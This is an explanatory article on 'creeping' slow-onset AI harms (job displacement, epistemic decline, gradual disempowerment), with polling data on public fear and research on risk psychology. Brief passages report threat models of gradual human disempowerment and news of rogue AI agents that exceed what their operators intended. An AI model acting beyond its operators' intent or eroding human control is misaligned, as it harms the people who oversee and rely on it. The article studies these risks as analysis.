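# Creeping risks and the psychology of slow-onset AI harms

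## What a creeping risk is and which AI harms are called one

A creeping risk is one whose harm builds in small steps, with no clear point at which it becomes a crisis. Antibiotic resistance is the usual example. Every unneeded prescription slightly raises the chance that some bacteria will survive the next course of treatment. No single prescription does noticeable damage, and nobody can name the day resistance went from being a nuisance on some hospital wards to being a danger to routine surgery. Climate change and biodiversity loss build in much the same way.

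Since 2024 some philosophers and AI researchers have argued that artificial intelligence (AI) may also do harm in this way. On their account, people could gradually lose paid work, find it harder to establish what is true, and have less say in how they live and who governs them, without the sudden catastrophe described in most writing about dangerous AI. This argument is often accompanied by the psychological claim that such harms fail to alarm people because nothing striking happens, nobody in particular causes them and no identifiable person gets hurt. Both claims depend on what counts as creeping, and writers on risk use several related terms without always distinguishing them.

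### Neighbouring terms

The International Risk Governance Council (IRGC), which advises policymakers, uses the term "slow-developing catastrophic risks". Its *Governance principles for slow-developing risks that may have potentially catastrophic consequences* describes them as risks whose growth is hard to notice at first, or hard for non-experts to notice, and which may end in a critical transition, where a system shifts abruptly from one state to another. A lake, for example, can absorb fertiliser from nearby fields for decades and stay clear, then turn murky within a few seasons. A creeping risk may or may not have such a threshold. Wages could fall by half a per cent a year for thirty years without ever causing an abrupt shift. Ten uneventful years are fair evidence about the eleventh if damage grows in proportion to its cause, but hardly any evidence if there is a threshold ahead.

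The idea of a creeping crisis comes from crisis management research. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard, 2020) defines it as a threat that develops gradually across time and places, and that endangers either values most of a society holds or the systems that keep people alive. Precursor events foreshadow the threat, which receives varying degrees of attention from politicians and the public, and the authorities address it only partly or insufficiently. (The printed definition has "impartially", presumably a slip for "partially".) A precursor event is a small eruption of the larger problem, such as an outbreak of forest fires in Sweden or a company's leak of personal data it has been gathering.

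This definition depends largely on how people respond to a threat, so a threat can enter or leave the category while the danger stays the same. AIDS killed people in the United States for years while politicians did not speak of it, and according to Boin and colleagues, the Reagan administration began to define the epidemic as a full-blown health crisis only when the film star Rock Hudson died of it in 1985. Including the response makes sense for students of crisis management, who want to know why governments react late. It is awkward for anyone who wants to find out whether slow harms get too little attention, because the definition already assumes that they do. "Creeping risk" is defined without reference to attention, so researchers can use the term without assuming the answer.

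Boin and colleagues also use a 2001 grid by Paul 't Hart and Boin that sorts crises only by how fast they begin and how fast they end.

| | Fast closure | Slow closure |
|---|---|---|
| Fast onset | Fast-burning crisis | Long-shadow crisis |
| Slow onset | Cathartic crisis | Slow-burning or creeping crisis |

Boin and colleagues use the Cuban missile crisis as their model of a fast-burning crisis, which has a clear beginning and end. A long-shadow crisis breaks out suddenly and then drags on, while a cathartic crisis builds for a long time and ends quickly once it reaches a critical point. These are ideal types, and real cases can move from one to another. Covid-19 is the article's leading example of a creeping crisis, yet only months passed between the first reports from China and the lockdowns in Europe. Boin and colleagues accept that a crisis may creep, speed up, erupt and then take years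 to fade.

Boin and colleagues distinguish a creeping crisis from chronic problems such as poverty, congested roads and budget shortages because it is new, full of uncertainty and capable of mobilising a whole society. A simpler test for a creeping risk is whether the problem is getting worse. A town whose traffic has been equally bad since 1990 has a chronic problem but not a creeping risk. Boin and colleagues list inequality as a chronic problem, but in a country where it widens every year it would count as a creeping risk. British officials use "chronic" differently. The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* of July 2025 applies it to long-term challenges that erode the economy, the community, the way of life or national security, and contrasts them with acute risks, which are events severe enough to need an emergency response. Its 26 chronic risks include the effects of AI, disinformation,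 antimicrobial resistance and biodiversity loss. Most of the 26 are creeping risks, though the analysis does not call them that. It adds that chronic risks can make acute ones more likely and more severe, as antimicrobial resistance does for outbreaks of infectious disease. The first visible sign of a slow harm may therefore be an ordinary emergency that goes unusually badly.

A creeping risk also differs from a rare sudden disaster, such as an asteroid strike or a reactor explosion, where the uncertainty is about whether it will happen. With a creeping risk, some of the harm has usually happened already, and people disagree about how much, how far it will go and whether it will stop by itself. Creeping risks therefore fall outside the routines of the professionals who deal with danger. In Encompass' *The twilight zone between crisis and risk management*, Boin and Martin Lodge observe that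 risk managers pass over creeping threats because they cannot define them or assess their consequences, and that crisis managers turn them away because the threats do not yet qualify as crises.

### Three AI harms

Economic displacement is the loss of jobs, wages or bargaining power as AI takes over paid work. An insurance company, for example, might halve its claims department over eight years without dismissing anyone. It stops hiring junior claims handlers because software now drafts their letters, and it does not replace older staff who retire. The remaining staff learn not to ask for a rise. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, counts lower wages and higher unemployment among the "systemic" harms of AI, which emerge from what many people and firms do at once rather than from a single agent or acute event. He thinks this outcome is especially plausible, and could be dramatic,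 if AI and robots can one day replace all human labour at an acceptable cost.

Epistemic degradation is a decline in people's ability, individually or collectively, to find out what is true. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a future in which people can no longer tell synthetic material from authentic documents. The damage reaches private life as well as politics, since a message in a relative's voice would no longer prove that the relative sent it. A voter who has seen three convincing but fake videos of a candidate taking a bribe may dismiss a fourth that is real. Bales mentions both parts of this harm, false belief and distrust of reliable information. But he classifies disinformation as misuse by malicious people rather than as systemic harm, so at least part of epistemic degradation has culprits. He also notes that disinformation campaigns, the best-known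 route from epistemic degradation to political damage, had plausibly had little effect on election results up to early 2025.

Loss of agency is a decline in people's ability to make and carry out their own decisions, as individuals or as societies. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) imagine a democracy in which politicians still decide, at least nominally, but ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law is. Elections continue, but a citizen who objects to a ruling can find no official who understands how it was reached. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) lists gradual loss of control as a catastrophic risk separate from sudden loss of control. He observes that leading AI companies' capability tests typically focus on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and sudden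 loss of control.

### Decisive and accumulative catastrophe

Discussions of AI have long separated such harms from existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity could not recover. When the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak about existential danger, he told CNN that his worries differed from those of Timnit Gebru, a critic of AI's ethical and social effects, whose concerns he did not regard as existentially serious. Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, disputes this separation and distinguishes two hypotheses about how an existential catastrophe could happen.

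The decisive hypothesis is that an AI existential catastrophe would come through an abrupt, large-scale event. The usual example is a superintelligent system that is told to make paperclips and seizes the world's resources, including humans, to make more of them. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Kasirzadeh quotes, treats a single decisive event as part of the meaning of "existential catastrophe". Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis is that smaller, less severe disruptions build up over time and weaken the systems society depends on, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

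A decisive catastrophe starts with a single superintelligence that affects nearly every system at once, and the damage keeps accelerating because nothing counteracts it. In an accumulative catastrophe, many ordinary AI systems each disrupt one area, such as markets or news, and the disruptions spread through particular connections and reinforce one another. Society partly recovers from some shocks, but each partial recovery leaves it slightly less able to absorb the next one. Kasirzadeh compares this with greenhouse gases, where each emission is minor but the combined effect may be irreversible.

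She illustrates the idea with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent own more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Surveillance is everywhere, and fabricated material has made rational public debate almost impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack knocks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust any source of news turn on each other, governments cannot coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

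By the definitions above, this is closer to IRGC's slow-developing catastrophic risk than to a creeping risk, since everything leads up to a trigger. Unlike the earlier damage, the trigger is an event with attackers and victims, but it comes when little can be done.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity carried on. She replies that today's world is far more tightly connected, and points to Covid-19, which grew from a local outbreak into a global emergency. The example only partly supports her reply, because although disruption spread quickly, economies and supply chains recovered, as the objector would expect. Another objection is that nobody could track so many small effects, let alone predict their sum. Kasirzadeh answers that the world itself is complex, and that a model that includes this complexity can at least direct people towards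 warning signs. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't help estimate how probable such a catastrophe is, and her story shows only that the idea of one is coherent. People who doubt that these harms could end civilisation may still accept that they could accumulate and do great damage, and Kasirzadeh also offers a weaker version of the hypothesis in which the harms are only catastrophic.

### Gradual disempowerment

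Kulveit and colleagues' gradual disempowerment hypothesis is that humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, as AI replaces human participation. This process needs no triggering event. The hypothesis starts from the question of why large institutions serve people as well as they do.

Institutions serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, choosing what to buy or going on strike. Kulveit and colleagues put more weight on the institutions' dependence on human work and thought, which is less visible. About 60 per cent of the national income of the United States has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of its economy. Firms cater to ordinary people because those people have money, which most of them earn by doing work that is useful to somebody. If AI does the work more cheaply, the income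 goes elsewhere, and in time firms turn their efforts away from the people who used to earn it.

The same argument applies to states. Governments that depend on taxes from workers have a reason to keep those workers educated and productive. Rulers who depend on soldiers and police cannot mistreat them, or the population they come from, beyond a certain point, because soldiers and police can refuse orders or stand aside during a revolt. Human officials also bring some judgement and mercy to applying the law. AI could weaken all of these constraints at once by producing the taxable profits, automating surveillance and force, and drafting and interpreting the rules. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which depend on oil or similar revenues. Their governments have little need of citizens' taxes and have also been less responsive to citizens.

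This can happen without anyone planning it. A company that insists on human oversight loses business to one that does not, and a government that keeps humans in every post fears falling behind its rivals. A remedy in one area can also worsen the problem in another. For example, if the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, it prevents poverty, but the state no longer depends on its citizens, while they rely on it for their income.

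The outcome might not even look like harm. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous but have less and less control, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to obtain land, energy or food while the economy booms by the usual measures. In the simplified model they use to illustrate automation, wages first rise, which would reassure observers for years, and then collapse before the last tasks have been automated.

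The argument's central step, that governments listen more to those they need, is a reasonable generalisation about the past, and the oil states fit it. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that established institutions can outlast the dependence that helped to create them. Pensioners fit the generalisation even less well. They do little paid work and don't serve in the army, yet governments in rich democracies work hard to win their support because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer, correctly, that a pensioner's vote counts only because working people staff the courts, ministries and police that honour the result, and that no society has yet tried to keep elections meaningful without such people. This lack of precedent also makes the hypothesis very hard to test.

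### Slow compared with what?

AI's effects on society can be slow even though its capabilities have improved quickly since 2024. Systems can improve faster than firms, schools and governments adopt them, and adoption can come before any effect on wages, beliefs or institutions. For example, an insurer with excellent software still has to deal with contracts, regulators and staff.

Much of the argument for gradual harm assumes a gap like this. Bales assumes that change will be faster than today but slow enough for people to engage with it, at least if they use AI tools and build nimbler institutions. He sets aside radical change over weeks, days or hours, and says he does not argue for this assumption. Kulveit and colleagues likewise describe a future without sharp jumps in capability. Neither account would fit if improvements in AI affected the labour market immediately.

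The job losses Kasirzadeh describes would be a creeping risk only if most displaced workers found other work, at lower pay or in worse conditions, so that the harm was spread thinly and never appeared as a wave of unemployment. In her scenario, AI spreads through industry from the late 2020s and eliminates nearly 40 per cent of existing jobs by 2040, or about three in every hundred each year. If the people who held those jobs found no other work, unemployment would rise by five percentage points in less than two years. That is roughly what happened in the United States between the end of 2007 and the autumn of 2009, when the rise was easy to notice.

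"Creeping" is a relative word. Boin and colleagues use it to mean slow compared with other kinds of event, and they include threats that go unrecognised for months as well as for decades. An AI harm can be too slow to hold people's attention and still too fast for the institutions that would have to deal with it. A harm that takes six years to unfold is slow compared with the news and with a term of office, and politicians may ignore consequences that will arrive after they have left. But six years is short for someone training to be a doctor, and for regulators, whom Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to outpace.

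Of the three AI harms, economic displacement fits the definition least securely. If employers start dismissing people in large numbers, the job losses will appear in the statistics within months and can be tied to dates and companies. Displacement creeps where vacancies never open and pay does not rise. Epistemic degradation is difficult to time at all, because there is no agreed measure of how well a public knows things. Loss of agency fits the definition best, and would do so even if it happened quickly, because ministers could hand over most of their real decisions within a few years while elections continued, ministries stayed open and ministers still signed the documents. A risk therefore creeps mainly because it has no landmark event, and slowness is only the most common reason it lacks one.

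### The argument in five premises

The case for worrying that people will respond too weakly to gradual AI harm has five premises.

1. The social harms of AI build gradually.
2. They lack event, agent and victim cues, the three features that make a harm easy to notice and condemn: something happened, someone did it, and someone identifiable was hurt.
3. Such cues produce a sense of urgency.
4. Without urgency, societies respond too little.
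5. That weak response is a mistake.

The argument works only if the third premise means that urgency rarely arises without the cues, which is a much stronger claim than the premise as worded. A plane crash produces urgency, but personal experience or a warning from someone people trust might do so too. Polls that find high concern about a gradual harm count against the stronger claim, unless people can be very concerned about something and still feel no need to act on it now.

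The cues are also missing from some harms but not others. Wage stagnation across a whole economy has no author, while a forged video has one and often has an identifiable victim.

The evidence linking urgency to action is mixed. The British government drew up its register of chronic risks so that it would not have to wait for an emergency, which suggests that officials can attend to slow harm without public alarm, although listing risks is much easier than acting on them. Boin and colleagues argue that a society may recognise a creeping crisis and choose to live with it because it depends on whatever produces the threat, such as cheap antibiotics, petrol cars or large-scale data collection. A weak response to AI might have the same cause, in which case more vivid warnings would not change it.

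The last premise is a judgement of value as well as fact. Calm is an error only if the harm will be serious and people will not adapt to it in time, which those who expect adaptation deny. Acting early also has risks. Boin and colleagues warn that many problems go away by themselves, that a remedy can do more harm than the problem it is meant to solve, and that a government that imposes drastic measures while the danger is still uncertain may quickly lose the public's trust.

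## Whether people fear lost jobs and misinformation more than extinction

Most surveys that ask about both have found that people fear a slow loss of jobs more than an AI catastrophe. The opposite should be true if people feared only harms with a striking event, a culprit and a victim. Large majorities of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, and misinformation often ranks first when people rate a list of worries. Extinction used to rank far lower, although by September 2026 most Americans saw at least a moderate risk of it.

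Whether these answers amount to alarm depends on what the pollster measured. Concern is how worried people say they are when asked about a harm. Salience is how readily they think of it unprompted and how high they rank it against other problems. Policy priority is whether they want the government to deal with it ahead of other things, and behaviour is what they do about it themselves. The same person can therefore count as alarmed in one poll and indifferent in another. A bookkeeper might tell a pollster that she is very worried about AI and jobs, but name housing costs as the country's main problem. She might also support a law on AI when someone describes one to her, but never write to her representative.

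### Expecting fewer jobs and worrying about them

Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 American adults on 22–28 June 2026 and found that 71 per cent thought AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64 per cent in 2024. Only 5 per cent expected more jobs. When Gallup (2026) asked about the next ten years, 79 per cent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 73 per cent in 2025. Quinnipiac University interviewed 1,397 adults by phone in mid-March and found that 70 per cent thought AI was likely to reduce job opportunities, up 14 points from a year earlier (Birnbaum, 2026).

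Oddly, more people expect losses within ten years than within twenty, perhaps partly because 14 per cent of Pew's respondents said they were not sure. Gaps of this size between polls mean little. The rise within each of the three polls is better evidence.

People can expect AI to reduce the number of jobs without worrying about it. *Americans fear AI permanently displacing workers, Reuters/Ipsos poll finds* (Our Today, 2025) reports that 71 per cent of respondents in August 2025 were concerned that AI would be "putting too many people out of work permanently". In June 2026, Reuters and Ipsos asked 4,531 adults about their own households. Konduparty (2026) reports that 53 per cent worried that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work, while 37 per cent did not and the rest were unsure or gave no answer. In the same poll, 73 per cent were worried about the increased use of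 AI in general. The figure in 2023 was 68 per cent, according to *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out of work* (Lange and Rozen, 2026).

The drop from 71 to 53 per cent fits a pattern in which people worry more about AI's effects on society than on their own lives. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, April 2026) describes a Fox News poll in which voters who thought AI hurt American job creation outnumbered those who thought it helped by 35 points. For people's daily lives the margin was 5 points. The clearest evidence comes from *What concerns people about AI?* (Travis M.), a study for the website Clearer Thinking, because the same 403 Americans answered questions about both society and their own lives in October 2025. Among them, 55 per cent were highly concerned about AI's effects on society and 35 per cent about its effects on their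 own lives. Some 43 per cent worried more for society than for themselves, and only 2.4 per cent worried more for themselves.

It can be reasonable to worry more about the country than about oneself. If AI eliminated one job in ten, most people would keep theirs. But people feel less pressure to act when the threat is to other people's jobs, so the personal figure is probably the better measure of urgency. Even that figure is higher than one would expect if slow-onset harms failed to alarm people.

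The most widely quoted question about AI is harder to interpret because it measures a balance of feelings. Pew Research Center asks whether the "increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel mainly excited, mainly concerned, or both equally. In June 2026, 52 per cent were more concerned, up from 37 per cent in 2021, while 9 per cent were more excited and 37 per cent felt both equally. Someone who is both terrified of AI and thrilled by it goes into the same group as someone who has hardly thought about it.

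### Comparisons within one survey

Questions about extinction are at least as sensitive to wording. In August 2025 YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked 1,128 American citizens which of several things were "the most likely to cause human extinction" and let them choose up to three. Nuclear war came first with 55 per cent. In a similar YouGov survey across several Western countries, only 9 to 16 per cent included robots or AI among their three. The others may still have worried about AI, since anyone who feared it slightly less than war, climate change and a pandemic had no choices left for it.

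Survey answers depend so much on wording that fears of gradual harms and of extinction can be compared only when the same people answer similar questions about both. A YouGov poll in March 2026 came close, but it asked about technology in general rather than AI. It found that 84 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and 79 per cent about its effect on children's development, while 41 per cent were concerned that a technology would end the human race, including 14 per cent who were very concerned.

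Travis M. asked participants to rate 16 possible harms from AI, from "not at all concerned" to "extremely concerned". They were most concerned about misinformation, followed by scams, authoritarian control and the elimination of jobs. Superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans in nearly every domain, fell into a broad middle group. But the list had no separate item for extinction, and not everyone who can imagine superintelligence fears it. A single underlying factor accounted for about half of the variation across the 16 items, so a high score for one harm partly reflects general unease about AI.

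One large survey found hardly any gap between concern about jobs and concern about losing control of AI. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, report that 57 per cent were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60 per cent about its effect on relationships. They put concern about losing control of AI at around 60 per cent in various polls, including this one. Losing control is vaguer than extinction, however, and respondents may have had milder outcomes in mind.

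The most careful comparison is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), in which Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether talk of extinction draws attention away from the damage AI is already doing. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

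Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as an existential threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the results. Across the experiments, they asked participants how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant the impact would be if they happened.

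In the June experiment, participants rated immediate harms clearly higher than existential ones for both capability and likelihood, but about the same for impact. On a scale from 1 to 5, the existential headlines raised AI's perceived capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 in February and 0.25 in June. Their effects on views of immediate harms were inconsistent. In February they raised AI's perceived capability to cause such harms by 0.18. In May they lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. In June they raised perceived impact by 0.11, which could easily be chance. Alarm about extinction therefore doesn't seem to make people worry less about immediate harms.

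Hoes and Gilardi conclude that people are much more concerned about immediate risks, but their measures of capability, likelihood and impact capture beliefs about AI and do not measure worry directly. Participants also rated the impact of an existential catastrophe about as high as that of misinformation or bias, probably because they used the upper part of the scale for anything serious. If so, the ratings cannot show how much worse they thought extinction would be. Immediate harms are also not always gradual, as deepfake pornography shows. The experiments do show that in 2024 people found familiar harms much more probable than extinction, whichever headlines they had just read.

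### September 2026

More than two years later, warnings about catastrophe were harder to miss. Landymore (2026) recounts in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* that in September 2026 a researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic, accusing it of "gambling with our lives", and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to slow down together. There were also widely reported warnings about rogue AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves and go beyond what their operators intended.

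The research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for *Politico* on 13–15 September, days after the resignation. According to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 17 per cent believed AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. Landymore adds that 22 per cent saw a very small risk or none, and that 26 per cent thought the industry's warnings were a marketing stunt. Headlines reported the 63 per cent who saw at least a moderate risk, but people who call a risk moderate may still think the disaster probably won't happen.

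CBS News and YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults on 16–18 September. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports wide concern about jobs. A majority also worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use the models to harm others. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reports that 73 per cent of Americans were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", roughly half of them very concerned and half somewhat. When asked to choose, 52 per cent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent about autonomous agents doing so.

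This 73 per cent is not directly comparable with the 70 per cent who told Quinnipiac in March that AI would reduce job opportunities, because it measures worry about a possible event rather than belief that one is likely. To find out whether the gap between fear of extinction and fear of job losses has narrowed, a pollster would have to ask similar samples the same two questions before and after the summer.

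The nearest substitute is a trend in concern about extinction alone. In 2023, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned about AI causing the end of humanity. By September 2026 the figure for liberals had risen to 61 per cent, while the figure for conservatives was almost unchanged at 44 per cent. If the news alone had caused the increase, it should have affected conservatives too, unless they saw different news or trusted it less. Majority alarm about catastrophe dates back to at least May 2023, when 61 per cent of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos poll believed that AI could threaten civilisation, as The Star's *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reported.

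Concern about extinction has probably grown since Hoes and Gilardi ran their experiments, and it would now be wrong to call it a minority worry. But expectations of job loss were rising too, so the gap between the two may have changed less than the September headlines suggest. The share of Quinnipiac's respondents who thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives barely changed, from 55 per cent in March to 53 per cent in September.

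Fear of catastrophe is also common outside the United States. Public First also put its questions to more than 2,000 people in each of Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada and France. Across the six countries, 55 to 65 per cent saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and on average 12 per cent thought this almost certain, according to the Ukrainian-language report *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026). Other foreign polls measure more general unease. The Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that 64 per cent of respondents in Australia believe the risks of AI to society outweigh the benefits, up from 52 per cent in 2024. King's College London (2026) surveyed 2,000 people in the United Kingdom in April, and 41 per cent agreed that they were afraid of AI.

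### Concern without salience

People can be very concerned about a risk and still give it very low priority. Between 29 May and 3 June 2026, the magazine *The Argument* surveyed 3,008 registered American voters. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27 per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, while 6 per cent listed AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction was likely but did not list AI among their top two issues.

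By subtraction, only about 2 per cent of voters both expected extinction and ranked AI as a top issue. That is roughly one in fourteen of those who expected extinction, hardly more than the share among all voters. Rounding makes these figures approximate, but believing that AI will probably kill everyone seems to have had almost no effect on whether a voter treated it as a leading political issue. Some may have thought that nothing could be done, and others may have answered a question they had never considered and forgotten it by the next one, so neither group would have meant "likely" in the way someone making plans would.

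Trippenbach and colleagues found that AI had low salience in the Seismic survey too. People in all five countries ranked its use as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. Such rankings can understate worry about AI, because someone who fears losing her job to software can reasonably choose "unemployment" instead.

An Australian survey shows how much an issue's label matters. Minderoo's *AI attitudes report February 2026* (2026) found that in January 2026, 83 per cent of 2,010 adults rated the future of employment as very or moderately important to them personally, compared with 80 per cent for misinformation and fake news and 68 per cent for "Artificial Intelligence (AI)". A low rank for AI is therefore poor evidence that people neglect what AI may do to work or public knowledge. It is better evidence that they don't think of these as AI problems,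 which still matters to anyone who wants voters to demand AI policy.

Chapman University's annual survey of American fears seems to point the other way. The results were published in October 2026 from data collected in the spring, and Marketplace's *Americans increasingly fear AI, new survey finds* (2026) reports that AI was in the top ten for the first time. Fear of AI harming the political process came third, after corrupt government officials and another world war, and fear of AI hurting the economy came seventh. Fear of AI replacing humans at work was lower, though still in the top 25. The survey measures how frightening people find the items it lists, which does not necessarily determine how they vote. Still, broad damage to politics and the economy, which has no single moment or victim, frightened people more than the replacement of workers.

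Polls appear to show strong support for regulation. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86 per cent favoured independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slowed development, and 74 per cent thought it very important for the country to establish guardrails. In the *Politico* poll, 48 per cent wanted a pause in development and 31 per cent wanted to continue. The question about standards mentions slower development, but respondents would not notice that drawback. Automation policies with more obvious drawbacks are less popular. Voters in *The Argument*'s survey opposed a ban on automation in most industries, with exceptions only for software engineering and manufacturing, where exposure to AI is already greatest.

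### What people say would move them to act

On 20–21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans to see which of 18 messages about AI would make them most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Respondents saw four messages at a time, chose the most and the least compelling, and repeated this 15 times with different sets. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating every message highly.

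Jobs was the strongest of the six themes, followed by children, and existential risk came last overall. Existential risk ranked highest among people aged 18 to 24, who put it fourth. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute its low ranking partly to people's tendency to avoid thinking about death, and partly to their having nothing in their own experience to compare it with. They argue that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead.

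The researchers have an interest in the answer, since they work for the Seismic Foundation, a campaign agency and a think tank, and their stated aim is to mobilise the public. Their method is also limited because it ranks messages against each other, so one must rank first even if none would get anyone to sign anything. The focus groups suggest this may be true of messages about jobs. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with political action, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility.

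Internet searches are cruder evidence, but they record something people did. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through open letters and an international summit on AI safety, and rose only in late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. One of the dead was a teenager, Adam Raine, whose parents sued. An identifiable victim and a lawsuit apparently drew interest that years of warnings had not. However, this is a single episode, and people who search for a term have not necessarily decided to act.

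### What needs explaining

Americans already worry about gradual AI harms, at least job loss and misinformation, so psychology does not have to explain a lack of concern about these. A growing number expect job losses, half worry about their own household, and in one survey that offered both, they rated misinformation above more dramatic dangers. If the argument about creeping risks is right about jobs, it must explain a lack of urgency, that is, why people who are worried about work still rank AI below other problems or treat the threat as a private matter of retraining. AI's low rank may be partly an artefact of rankings that list "AI" and "unemployment" as competing problems.

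The argument may fit less familiar harms better, especially loss of agency. Travis M. included two versions of it. Authoritarian control, in which regimes or other powerful bodies use AI to watch and suppress people, ranked third of the 16 harms. The gradual ceding of major decisions to AI systems ranked below the top four, though participants were still somewhat concerned about it on average. Authoritarian control has a villain, as does corporate power, which CBS News (2026) found most Americans suspect AI companies of seeking. Ceding decisions to AI has no villain, but it is also more abstract and fewer people have seen it happen, so the missing villain may not explain its lower score.

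Experts do not agree on how to rank AI risks either. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts chose the three areas of AI risk that most concerned them for 2025–2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with only 26.8 per cent, followed by the centralisation of power with 23.5 per cent and the loss of a shared sense of reality with 21.6 per cent. Given this disagreement, a member of the public who ranks loss of agency in the middle of the list is not obviously wrong.

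## Why gradual change is hard to feel as danger

People can know a risk is growing without fearing it. If fear prompts action more than knowledge does, someone could truthfully tell a pollster that AI worries her and still do nothing about it.

Psychologists who take this view usually distinguish two ways of judging a risk. Experiential processing relies on feeling, association and personal experience, as when a driver brakes because a child has run into the road. Analytic processing relies on statistics, rules and explicit reasoning, as when an actuary prices car insurance for 19-year-olds. *Risk as Analysis and Risk as Feelings* (Slovic, Finucane and colleagues, 2004) describes the first as intuitive, fast and mostly automatic, and the second as slow, effortful and under conscious control.

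In *Risk as Feelings*, Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001) argue that people's feelings about a risk can differ from their analysis of it, and that their behaviour then often follows their feelings. Someone with a phobia of flying may know the accident figures and still take the train. Weber (2006) applies this to climate change in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*. In her view, analysis shows that warming is serious, but the damage is too delayed, abstract and statistical to provoke a strong emotional reaction, so people are not alarmed enough to take precautions.

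### What makes a risk frightening

Fear depends heavily on how soon something will happen. In one experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, participants learned that they would receive a strong electric shock in 3, 6 or 12 minutes. The 12-minute group had a lower average heart rate than the other two. In another experiment, students could earn a dollar by telling a joke in front of their class the following week. Nine agreed, but six of them backed out when the day came. None of the 49 who had declined changed their minds. A creeping risk has no set date, so it may never produce this last-minute rise in fear.

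Fear also responds only weakly to probability. Participants in a study by Rottenstreich and Hsee said they would pay about $1 to avoid a 1 per cent chance of losing $20, and $18 to avoid a 99 per cent chance. They would pay $7 to avoid a 1 per cent chance of a brief, painful shock, but only $10 to avoid a 99 per cent chance. Loewenstein and colleagues infer that people react strongly when a frightening outcome becomes possible at all, and much less as it becomes more probable. If this is right, people would feel little extra fear as a creeping risk grew from fairly likely to very likely, even though that increase might account for most of the danger.

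These studies dealt with shocks, small payments and embarrassment, over minutes or days. They make it plausible that a harm spread over decades would cause little fear, but none of them tested a harm that slow.

### Choices from experience and from description

Weber believes that people come to feel at risk through personal experience or statistical descriptions, and that experience is more effective. The best-known comparison of the two is *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), in which Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students in Israel choices between simple gambles. Half the students read the payoffs and their probabilities. The others saw two unlabelled buttons, and each click showed one random outcome from that button's gamble. They could click as often as they liked before choosing which gamble to play for real money, at two cents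 a point.

| First option | Second option | Chose first option from description | Chose first option from experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Certain gain of 3 | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 44% |
| Certain loss of 3 | 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
| Certain loss of 3 | 80% chance of losing 4 | 28% | 56% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Certain gain of 3 | 48% | 20% |
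| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |

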